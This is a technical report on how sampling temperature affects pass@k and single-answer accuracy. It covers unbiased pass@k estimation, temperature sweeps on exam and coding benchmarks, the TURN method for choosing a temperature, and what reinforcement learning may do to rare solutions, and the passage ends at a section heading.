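# How sampling temperature affects pass@k and answer quality, and what it shows about solutions lost in training

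## Background: temperature, repeated attempts and the models compared

Sampling temperature controls how random a language model's output is. At a low temperature the model mostly samples the most probable next token, and at a high temperature it samples less probable tokens more often. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is the ordinary accuracy of a single sampled answer. Temperature matters for pass@k because a second attempt is useful only if it can differ from the first, and temperature is the most direct control over how much attempts differ.

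Pass@k began as a way to grade computer programs, which can be checked by running them against tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave it the form that later work commonly uses and found that the best temperature rises with the number of attempts. More recently, researchers have used it to compare a model before and after training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported that models trained by reinforcement learning do better on a single attempt, but the models they started from do better when both get many attempts. It is harder to tell whether such a result means that training destroyed solutions or only made them rare, and the answer depends on details of how sampling and counting work.

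### From scores to sampled text

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. From the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A procedure called a decoder then converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token in proportion to them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the draw as a lookup in which the probabilities divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token, and a pseudo-random number selects the token whose segment it falls in. That token is added to the text and the calculation repeats. Each draw therefore changes the scores for all later draws, and one different token near the beginning can lead to an answer that uses a different method.

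Temperature, written T, enters where scores become probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A toy vocabulary of three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, gives these probabilities (rounding makes some rows miss 1 slightly):

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
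|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The tokens' scores and ranking are the same in every row, but the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities changes with temperature and equals exp(score difference / T). The first token is about 7.4 times as likely as the second at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2. The least likely token gains most proportionally, rising from under 2% at T = 0.5 to 19% at T = 2. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common whether they start a useful approach or drop a minus sign.

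The second effect is larger for longer answers. Suppose an answer is 1,000 tokens long and each sampled token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an error that ruins the answer. About 10% of answers will then be wrong for that reason. If a higher temperature raises the risk per token to 1 in 1,000, 63% will be.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software that offers this setting instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Apart from the effects of small numerical differences in how a server runs the model, repeated attempts are then identical, so pass@k is no higher than pass@1.

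Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before the draw. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, for example 0.95. Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction, for example 0.05, of the top token's probability. La Rosa (2026) points out in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that both rules work on probabilities, which temperature changes, so the order of the two steps matters. In the toy case with top-p at 0.9, a system that applies the temperature first drops the third token at T = 1, where the first two together reach 0.91, but keeps it at T = 2, where they reach only 0.81. A system that truncates first removes the third token at every temperature. The order therefore affects whether raising the temperature can turn up rare solutions.

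La Rosa puts typical default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0. In July 2026, the default was 0.6 in the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in the inference program llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What pass@k counts

Take one problem, one model and one group of settings, and let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

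pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.05), its pass@10 on that problem is 40% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. Pass@k at large k therefore depends mostly on how many problems the model has an appreciable chance of solving, and very little on how large that chance is.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, treat the p in this formula as a property of the whole evaluation, not just the model. The evaluation includes the prompt, the temperature, the rule for extracting an answer, the scorer and the token budget. The token budget is the maximum length allowed for an answer, and an answer cut off at that limit counts as wrong. Changing any part of the evaluation changes p, and therefore the whole curve.

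Pass@k for a set of problems is computed for each problem and then averaged. Putting the average success chance into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives too high a result whenever k exceeds 1 and the problems differ in difficulty. For example, if a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its mean success chance is 0.5, and the formula applied to that mean gives a pass@10 of 99.9%. The true figure is 50%, however many attempts are made. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use a less extreme mixture, in which three quarters of tasks have a success chance of 0.2 and one quarter have 0.8, for a mean of 0.35. With five attempts, the correct average is 0.75 × 0.672 + 0.25 × 0.9997, or about 0.75, whereas applying the formula to the mean gives 0.88. The overestimate arises because the curve flattens as p grows.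 A higher success chance on an easy problem adds little to its pass@k, but averaging first spreads that increase over the hard problems, where it would add more.

Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore have different pass@k. A second model that solved each of the two problems half the time would also have a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 would be 99.9%. A model can also have a higher pass@1 than another but a lower pass@100, if its successes fall on fewer problems. Two pass@k curves can cross just because the models' success chances are spread differently over the problems.

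### Estimating it from a limited number of samples

Nobody knows p exactly. An evaluator draws n answers to a problem, counts the c correct ones, and estimates from these. The tempting course is to take c/n for p and use the formula above. Chen and colleagues showed that this plug-in estimate is too low on average, and proposed instead

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items out of a, and k may not exceed n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers, out of the n drawn, that contain no correct one. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5 there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them consist entirely of failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67.

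The new estimator is unbiased because any particular group of k independent attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over all such groups does not change that expectation. The plug-in formula instead amounts to drawing k answers from the n with replacement, so it can count the same failed answer several times.

If p is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.67, and the plug-in formula gives exactly that when two of ten attempts succeed. But a model with p = 0.2 will often succeed once, four times or not at all in ten attempts. Averaged over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, the estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 0.67 and the plug-in formula gives 0.59. The correction matters most when n is close to k, though Chen and colleagues found that a gap remained even when n was more than five times k. They used 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100.

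The n answers must be separate full attempts. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe evaluations of coding agents that instead used the number of unit tests as n and the number passed as c, all from one attempt. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although neither program works. In their simulated benchmark, this misuse turned true scores between 0 and 0.12 into reported scores between 0.96 and 0.98.

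More attempts also don't make up for a shortage of problems. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 results as independent tasks gave a standard error of 0.025 for the mean success rate, while accounting for there being only 20 tasks gave 0.073, nearly three times as much. Further attempts give a more precise score on those 20 tasks, but little information about how the model would do on others. This alone is reason to doubt a gap of a few points between two models on a small competition set, however many answers went into it.

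### When every sample fails

When none of n attempts succeeds, the estimator returns zero for every k up to n, but the true chance of success per attempt, p, may still be well above zero. We can rule out only values of p that would make n failures in a row less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which is about 3% for 100 failed attempts and 0.3% for 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing harms in medical studies, gives this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30 and also warns that a trial that records no case of a side effect has not shown that the drug never causes one. If p were at the upper limit, another n attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

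Calling a problem "unsolved" therefore doesn't mean that the model can't solve it. Singh and Singh reanalysed a public collection of 10,000 graded answers per problem. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved one problem 13 times in 10,000. An evaluator would have had about an 88% chance of seeing no correct answer in 100 attempts, and about a 27% chance in 1,000. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, 87 of 140 problems had no success in 10,000 attempts. Even for those, we can conclude only that p is probably under 0.03%.

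The same paper shows that with n samples per problem, the counts of correct answers determine average pass@k only up to k = n. Beyond that, estimates generally depend on an assumption about how many very hard problems there are and how hard they are. In four configurations from the public data, 16 samples per problem left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by factors ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600. Adding problems while keeping 16 samples each does not remove this uncertainty.

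Without top-p or min-p truncation, every token has a positive probability at any temperature above zero, so every finite answer does too. Yue and colleagues grant that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they are interested in practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. With truncation, some tokens have a probability of exactly zero, and a solution that needs one of them is impossible to sample at that setting, however many attempts are made. That zero comes from the sampling setting, and a different setting may remove it.

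### A perfect checker, a vote and a fallible judge

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the model's k attempts is correct. It assumes that something can identify a correct attempt without error. Chen and colleagues describe this as an oracle that knows the unit tests and picks the best sample. A person asking for an answer usually has no oracle and must choose some other way.

Codex-S, a model fine-tuned to write short Python functions, solved 37.7% of 164 hand-written programming problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem and the tests available to pick a working one, it solved 77.5%. It solved 44.5% when the choice was instead the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, a rough measure of the model's confidence. The extra samples added about 40 percentage points with the tests and about 7 without them.

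Another common rule is majority voting, which samples many answers and submits the most frequent one. It needs no checker, but the answers must be able to match exactly, so it works for numbers but not for essays. If the right answer comes up in 20% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 40%, pass@16 is 97%, but the vote usually goes to the wrong answer, and drawing more samples makes that more likely. Majority voting therefore misses the rare correct solutions that arguments over lost capabilities are about.

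An imperfect judge, whether a person or a second model, falls in between. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and the judge accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, only about 17% of the accepted answers are correct. More sampling drives pass@k towards 100%, but an answer picked at random from the accepted ones is still wrong about five times in six.

Yue and colleagues chose pass@k over selection by a vote or a judge because either could pass over a correct answer that the model had produced. Pass@k is a fair measure of what a model can reach, provided the checker is sound. In mathematics, the usual checker compares only final answers, so it will accept some lucky guesses over many attempts. Pass@k with a large k is the wrong measure for predicting what a user will receive. Milletarì and Kundu also note that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current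 model and neither predicts nor bounds what the model could do after more training.

### The kinds of training

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. The text used to train base models is no longer just whatever the web contains, however. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model whose developers followed up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining with 100 billion more, and deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the second batch.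 A current base model may therefore have seen many worked problems before it receives the kind of further training Tülu 3 received.

Post-training is all the training that comes after text prediction. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns the question-and-answer format by reproducing example answers token by token. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that this step can leave a model either less varied or more varied than the data it imitates, depending on the model and the dataset.

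Preference tuning uses judgements of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on these judgements, then adjust the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Lambert stresses that preference tuning compares whole responses, and that much of what it shapes is style.

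*Tulu 3* (2024) gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, its name. The method keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In the version Yue and colleagues study, the model writes answers, a verifier gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the update makes rewarded answers more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. The model learns from its own samples, so a method that never appears in them earns no reward, even if it would work. RLVR can start from a base model, as in their mathematics experiments, or from a fine-tuned model, as in their coding experiments. In the second case, the fair comparison is with the fine-tuned model, which doesn't show the effects of earlier training.

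Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, often by supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3 Think, for example, learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Because the answers come from a teacher, the student can learn methods that it would almost never have sampled itself. Yue and colleagues sharply distinguish distillation from RLVR for this reason.

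Because of these differences, findings about RLVR may not hold for preference tuning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) show this most clearly. They followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through several training routes, sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. Models that went straight from the base to RLVR kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. The Think version, trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then RLVR, kept 38%, and nearly all of the loss occurred during fine-tuning. The Instruct version, trained for direct answers, kept 34%. In that version, the DPO step removed 23% of the base model's diversity and RLVR removed 5%.

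On GSM8K, the RLVR stage of the Instruct version alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the reward concentrating probability on one dominant correct strategy. A less diverse model does not necessarily solve fewer problems. All of their models, whether their outputs were varied or uniform, solved between 94% and 97% of the GSM8K problems within 16 attempts.

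## Sweeping temperature on exam questions and code

A model's score at one temperature can understate what it would achieve at another. To check for this, an evaluator can run a temperature sweep, which means giving the model the same problems at several temperatures, keeping every other setting the same, and plotting accuracy or pass@k against temperature. The best temperature depends on the number of attempts, the length of the answers and the model's training. On a small benchmark, chance alone can produce a peak in the plot.

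### Setting up a sweep

A sweep should extend past the temperature where scores stop rising. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. That range works well for single answers, but some models do best above 1 when they get many attempts. La Rosa tested 13 open models at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 and found that several break down above 1.0, but the spacing was too wide to show exactly where. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) describes a sweep with typically 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, enough to plot a model's chance of solving a single problem against temperature.

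At every temperature, the evaluator needs at least as many samples per problem as the largest k of interest, so a sweep soon takes a lot of compute. For example, testing 11 temperatures on 30 problems, with 256 samples per problem at each temperature, requires 84,480 answers.

Top-p should stay fixed in a temperature sweep, because it changes the effect of a high temperature. *PennyCoder* (2025) tests a model that writes quantum-computing code on 264 tasks. With top-p at 0.5, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 lowered the pass rate from 44% to 33%. With top-p at 1, which means no truncation, the same increase lowered it from 38% to 6%.

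The token budget can distort results at both low and high temperatures. At low temperatures, some reasoning models keep writing until they hit the limit. *Ceiling-Clipped Acceptance Histograms Indicate Stranded Speed-up in Block-Diffusion Speculative Decoding* (2026), a study of faster text generation, reports that Qwen3-8B gave runaway answers to 36–38% of prompts from the mathematics competition AIME under greedy decoding, but almost never at T = 1. At high temperatures, text can become incoherent and run to the limit too.

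A tight token budget also cuts off good answers. La Rosa allowed 1,024 tokens on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, and at T = 0.7 OLMo-3 reached that limit on 47% of its answers and Qwen3.5 on 29%. In an audited sample of answers from other models, all of the cut-off Llama-3.1 answers were still coherent at T = 0.7, and all of them had degenerated at T = 1.3. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a cut-off answer was coherent or had degenerated. Evaluators should set a generous budget (Hochlehnert and colleagues used 32,768 tokens) and record how often answers reach it at each temperature.

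### How far chance and settings move a score

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores change when the model stays the same. They ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds. The models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and most were developed for mathematical reasoning. A seed is the number that starts the pseudo-random draws, so runs that differ only in seed are repeated samples from one model. The researchers then varied other settings one at a time.

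| What changed | Values | Largest change in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 runs | 15 points |
| Temperature | 0 to 1, with top-p at 0.9 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1, with temperature at 0.8 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 5 clusters | 8 points |

The seed and cluster figures are for AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged the temperature and top-p results over seeds, which removes much but not all of the chance variation. The choice of evaluation program could also matter. One model scored 22.2% under one program and 17.7% under another, though a second model scored 26.6% under both.

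Their results also show roughly how large an effect must be for a sweep to detect it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If an evaluator runs it once at each of two temperatures, a gap of up to about 13 points could easily be chance. With ten runs at each, the limit drops to about 4 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on benchmarks of this size.

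Picking the highest point on the curve biases its score upward. If 11 temperatures are equally good and the evaluator runs ten seeds at each, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.4 points better than it is, on average, by chance. Scoring fresh samples at the chosen temperature removes this bias.

The published results that Hochlehnert and colleagues collected used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, token budgets from 3,000 to 32,768, and 1 to 64 runs per pass@1 score. Some reported improvements disappeared when they reran the models under the same conditions. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10–15% from reinforcement learning on several benchmarks, but in the rerun Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for its starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model before comparing them. They found that, between 0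 and 1, higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but more variation between runs.

### Single answers between T = 0 and T = 1

An earlier sweep had found almost no effect in this range. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, on 100 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. The models answered each question ten times at each temperature. Renze and Guven also compared five prompting methods, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or telling the model that it was an expert, but only with GPT-3.5, which they also tested on a longer exam of 1,000 questions. Accuracy showed no statistically significant change between T = 0 and T = 1 for any model or prompting method, and the p-value for the longer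 exam was 0.40. They recommended T = 0 for problem solving because it makes results easier to reproduce and did not seem to reduce accuracy.

This evidence is weaker than it appears because of the statistical test. The study used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which is meant for separate groups, but all of its groups contained the same questions. The large differences between easy and hard questions therefore count as noise and can hide a small effect of temperature. The p-value was above 0.95 for seven of the nine models, although p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1 when a test is suitable and there is no effect. A test that compared each question with itself across temperatures would have been more sensitive.

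Multiple-choice questions can also hide faulty reasoning, because a model that reasons badly still has a 20–25% chance of guessing the right option out of four or five. The average score can also stay flat while success rates on individual questions change. Two of the ten subject exams, one on legal logic puzzles and one on mathematics, showed significant differences on the long test. Renze and Guven traced these to T = 0, where GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right either every time or never. At higher temperatures its success rates on individual questions were less extreme, but the average stayed about the same.

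That difference hardly matters for pass@1, but it matters a lot for pass@k. Suppose a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, but the model samples the right answer 40% of the time at T = 0.7. Greedy decoding will never solve the question, while ten samples at 0.7 will include a correct answer more than 99% of the time. So temperature could have a large effect on the success of repeated attempts even though Renze and Guven's curves are flat.

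For models that write long answers or act as agents, T = 0 can be a poor choice even for a single attempt. *Scrouting* (2026) describes an agent that searches a code repository for the files relevant to a task. On 450 tasks, the paper reports a success rate of 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with one sample at T = 0.9. The agent returned a result on only 21% of tasks with greedy decoding, compared with 72% with sampling. Recall on the returned results fell from 0.52 to 0.43, and multiplying recall by the share of tasks with a result gives the overall success rates. The higher temperature helped mainly because the agent returned a result more often, an effect unrelated to differences between repeated attempts.

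### Above T = 1

Renze and Guven extended the sweep for GPT-3.5 and found that its accuracy fell quickly above 1.0 and reached zero at about 1.6, where the text was incoherent. More recent models differ widely in how much accuracy they lose at higher temperatures. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of La Rosa's 13 models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. Of two models released in 2026, Qwen3.5-9B was among the six with large losses and Gemma-4-E4B was among the other seven.

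At temperature 1.3, the share of the fragile models' outputs that hit the token limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, but the models did not give more wrong answers. When Llama-3.1, Qwen3.5 and OLMo did finish an answer, their accuracy was within a point of greedy decoding on the same questions, so the high temperature mostly stopped these three from reaching an answer.

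Longer answers gave more opportunity for this. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, where answers were about half as long, only two of the 13 models lost more than 12 points. Training also mattered, since Hermes-3-8B lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro while Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from the same base model, lost 38. When La Rosa raised the temperature to 2.0 for three models, including two robust ones, all three collapsed under plain sampling. Truncation delayed or prevented the collapse but did not clearly help at temperatures where a model was still accurate. These tests used 50 questions per benchmark, with the models' extended reasoning switched off.

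*3DCodeBench* (2026) tests commercial models, with reasoning switched on, on writing code that builds a three-dimensional object. Its temperature sweep tested three Gemini 3 models from 0 to 2.0, with three seeds each. Gemini 3 Pro and Flash were roughly stable up to 1.5. The smaller Flash Lite did best at 0.7 and got worse above 1.0. All three were worst at 2.0, where Pro lost about 10 points on text prompts and 18 on image prompts. Greedy decoding also had a drawback, since Flash Lite used about 63,000 reasoning tokens per text task at T = 0.

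### Code with many attempts

The best temperature is often much higher when there are many attempts and a reliable checker. Chen and colleagues tested a range of temperatures on HumanEval, their set of 164 programming problems, with top-p fixed at 0.95. For a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attribute the rise to samples being more diverse at high temperatures.

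A made-up example with two problems shows how this works. At T = 0.2, a model solves the easy problem in 90% of attempts and the hard one in 0.1%. At T = 0.8, the figures are 60% and 2%. The lower temperature gives the better pass@1, 45% against 31%. With 100 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the easy problem at either temperature, so the difference in pass@100 comes from the hard one. Pass@100 is 55% at T = 0.2 and 93% at T = 0.8.

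Chen and colleagues repeated the sweep with Codex-S, their fine-tuned version of Codex. The best temperature was 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100, and for every k above 1 it was slightly higher than for Codex. They suggest that Codex-S may have learned a narrower distribution and that a higher temperature partly compensates for this. The formula for temperature makes this plausible. If training doubled the gap between every pair of token scores, doubling the temperature would restore the old probabilities exactly. Real training changes some gaps more than others, so no single temperature can fully restore the old probabilities.

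With each model at its own best temperature, Codex-S beat Codex by an average of 6.5 points on pass@1 and 15.1 points on pass@100. This fine-tuning helped more with 100 attempts than with one, unlike the reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues studied. Using Codex's best temperatures for both models would have understated the gain.

Later evidence also links training to the best temperature. In *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, using majority voting. The best temperature was lowest for the base model, higher for the instruction-tuned version and highest for a version fine-tuned on mathematics. Across a larger group of models, those whose token choices were less spread out on a task tended to have a higher best temperature. The correlation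 between spread and best temperature was −0.90 on MATH and −0.78 on the programming set MBPP. Du and colleagues suggest temperatures of 0.9–1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task and 0.5–0.7 for general ones. Comparing a base model with its trained version at a single temperature can therefore put either at a disadvantage.

Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *DOCE*, found even higher optimal temperatures. For CodeLlama-7B-Instruct with top-p at 0.95, pass@50 peaked between T = 1.6 and T = 1.8 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which are sets of basic programming problems with extra tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, it peaked between 1.2 and 1.4. Li and colleagues conclude that harder tasks call for lower temperatures. Longer programs could be part of the reason.

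Individual samples are poor at these temperatures. On HumanEval+ at T = 1.6, a random sample was correct 30% of the time, compared with 39% for greedy decoding, but at least one of the 50 samples was correct for 76% of problems. Li and colleagues reached 70% by running the programs on a few example tests and submitting the one whose outputs agreed most with the others. The truncation at 0.95 probably matters too, given how badly the PennyCoder model did at T = 1 without it. The usable temperature is also limited for some models. Above 1.2, DeepSeek's coding models became more likely to produce token numbers that don't exist in their vocabulary.

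But the best temperature does not always rise with k. In *Devstral*, Rozière, Neubig and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software issues from GitHub. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands for up to 100 turns.

| Temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 54.6% | 62.0% |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 52.2% | 62.2% |
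| 0.7 | 43.2% | 52.2% | 59.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.6% | 52.0% | 60.4% |

Higher temperatures brought no advantage at four attempts, which Rozière and colleagues call counter-intuitive. The differences are too small to show that lower temperatures are better, since each score has a standard error of up to about 2 points. But at T = 0.1 the agent still scored nearly 19 points higher with four attempts than with one, so its attempts clearly differed even at this low temperature. This is probably because small differences build up over many turns. If the agent opens a different file early on, every later step starts from different text. Rozière and colleagues note that even changing file timestamps can make attempts differ at T = 0.

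Four attempts are also too few to show what happens at 100. At larger k, the best temperature may still lie within the usual range. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a higher pass@256 at T = 0.6 than at 0.4 or 0.8 for a Qwen3-4B model after reinforcement learning.

### Finding a temperature without an answer key

A full sweep requires problems with known answers. Du and colleagues propose a cheaper method, TURN, which uses only the model's own probabilities. It relies on token entropy, a measure of how spread out the choice of the next token is:

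H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. For the three-token vocabulary in the background section, it is 0.44 at T = 0.5, 0.83 at T = 1 and 1.02 at T = 2, using natural logarithms. TURN works as follows:

1. Pick a problem at random and have the model write one answer at each temperature on a grid with steps of 0.1.
2. Calculate the entropy at every token of each answer, using the 1,000 most likely tokens, and average it over the answer.
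3. Repeat this for more randomly chosen problems, then average the results at each temperature.
4. Take the logarithm of the average entropy and find the first temperature at which the curve turns from concave to convex. Below this point, each step in temperature raises entropy by a smaller percentage than the step before. Above it, the percentages grow.
5. Use that temperature for majority voting. For best-of-N, where a scorer picks one of N answers, add 0.1, because a few more bad answers do little harm if the scorer can reject them.

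The turning point is meant to mark where the text starts to go off course. Du and colleagues checked this by making the model reproduce its greedy answer while they calculated entropy at higher temperatures. Entropy stayed low in this test and rose sharply only when the model continued from its own high-temperature text, so the flatter probabilities alone did not explain the jump.

They explain this with a simple simulation in which one improper token makes another more likely. The vocabulary has 10 proper tokens with scores around 0 and 30,000 improper ones with a score of −10. If all the proper scores are exactly 0, the chance of drawing an improper token is 0.2% at T = 0.7, 12% at T = 1 and 58% at T = 1.3. Each improper token raises the chance of drawing another from p to 1 − (1 − p)². Starting from 12%, three improper tokens in a row raise it to 23%, 40% and then 64%. A proper token lowers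 the chance again, so the model can recover from occasional errors at low temperatures but rarely at high ones.

Du and colleagues tested TURN against full sweeps with 256 samples per problem at each temperature. They used 13 models on 200 MATH problems with majority voting, and 13 on 100 MBPP problems with unit tests as a perfect scorer, which makes best-of-N the same as pass@k. TURN's predicted temperature fell in the range of temperatures that scored within 2 points of the best for 12 of the 13 models on MATH and 11 of the 13 on MBPP. The next table gives the average points lost at 128 samples compared with each model's best temperature.

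| Setting | Loss on MATH | Loss on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 for all models | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| T = 0.7 for all models | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| T = 0.9 for all models | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| T = 1.1 for all models | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| TURN | 0.3 | 0.6 |

TURN beat every fixed temperature, but it beat the best one by only about half a point on each benchmark. Some of the target ranges were also so wide that they were easy to hit. For one Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics, the range ran from 0.5 to 1.5. The method's main attraction is that it takes little computation. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, 40 rounds of sampling were enough to come within 0.2 points of the best temperature on average.

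TURN also gives the same temperature for any number of attempts, apart from the fixed addition of 0.1. Du and colleagues found that the best temperature range changed little beyond 32 samples, so using one temperature may be acceptable for large k, but it conflicts with the Codex results for small k. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so their tests are weak evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens before answering.

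### Which commercial models still allow it

Many of the strongest commercial models no longer let users choose a temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values return an error. In 2025, Anthropic still let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p, but not both. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* dates the removal of all three settings to Claude Opus 4.7.

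OpenAI ties temperature to reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. According to Braintrust, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, GPT-5.1 and later models accept a temperature only when the effort is "none", and the original GPT-5 never accepts one. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists effort levels from "low" to "max", but not "none". If the same rule applies, users cannot set its temperature.

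Google has been more permissive about temperature. The 3DCodeBench sweep used Gemini 3 models at high reasoning effort and could go up to the interface's maximum of 2.0. The documented default is 1.0.

When a provider locks a model's temperature, outside researchers can still sample many answers and calculate pass@k, but only at that setting. They cannot test whether the model's best temperature rises with the number of attempts, as it did for Codex.

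## Choosing one temperature or several for a given number of attempts

A user with k attempts at a problem can make them all at one temperature or spread them over several. In tests on models of up to 20 billion parameters, spreading them gained little over using a single temperature tuned to k, even though the best temperature differs from problem to problem.

### How one problem responds to temperature

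*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* reports the most detailed measurements. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B over a range of temperatures on LiveCodeBench, the mathematics set MATH-500, and Hi-ToM, which asks multiple-choice questions about what the characters in a story believe. For each problem, they measured a temperature profile, which is the model's chance of solving the problem in a single attempt as a function of temperature.

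Greedy decoding (T = 0) always gives the same answer, so every profile starts at 1 if that answer is correct and at 0 if it is wrong. Nearly all the profiles then have one of two shapes. Those that start at 1 decline as the temperature rises, while those that start at 0 climb to a single peak and then decline. For many easy problems that greedy decoding fails to solve, the peak is very close to T = 0, because a little randomness is enough to get the model away from its wrong answer.

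The fitting procedure allows at most one peak, so the fitted curves are not evidence that profiles have only one. Orly and colleagues report that very few problems departed from the single-peak pattern, and that most of those departures were hard to distinguish from chance.

A benchmark average can hide these changes, as it did in Renze and Guven's exam results. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B's pass@1 only slips from 58.5% to 56.7% between T = 0.1 and T = 1.4, while its pass@256 rises from 74.2% to 92.8%. (These percentages leave out problems that the model solved in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts even at their best temperature.)

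### Why the best temperature changes with k

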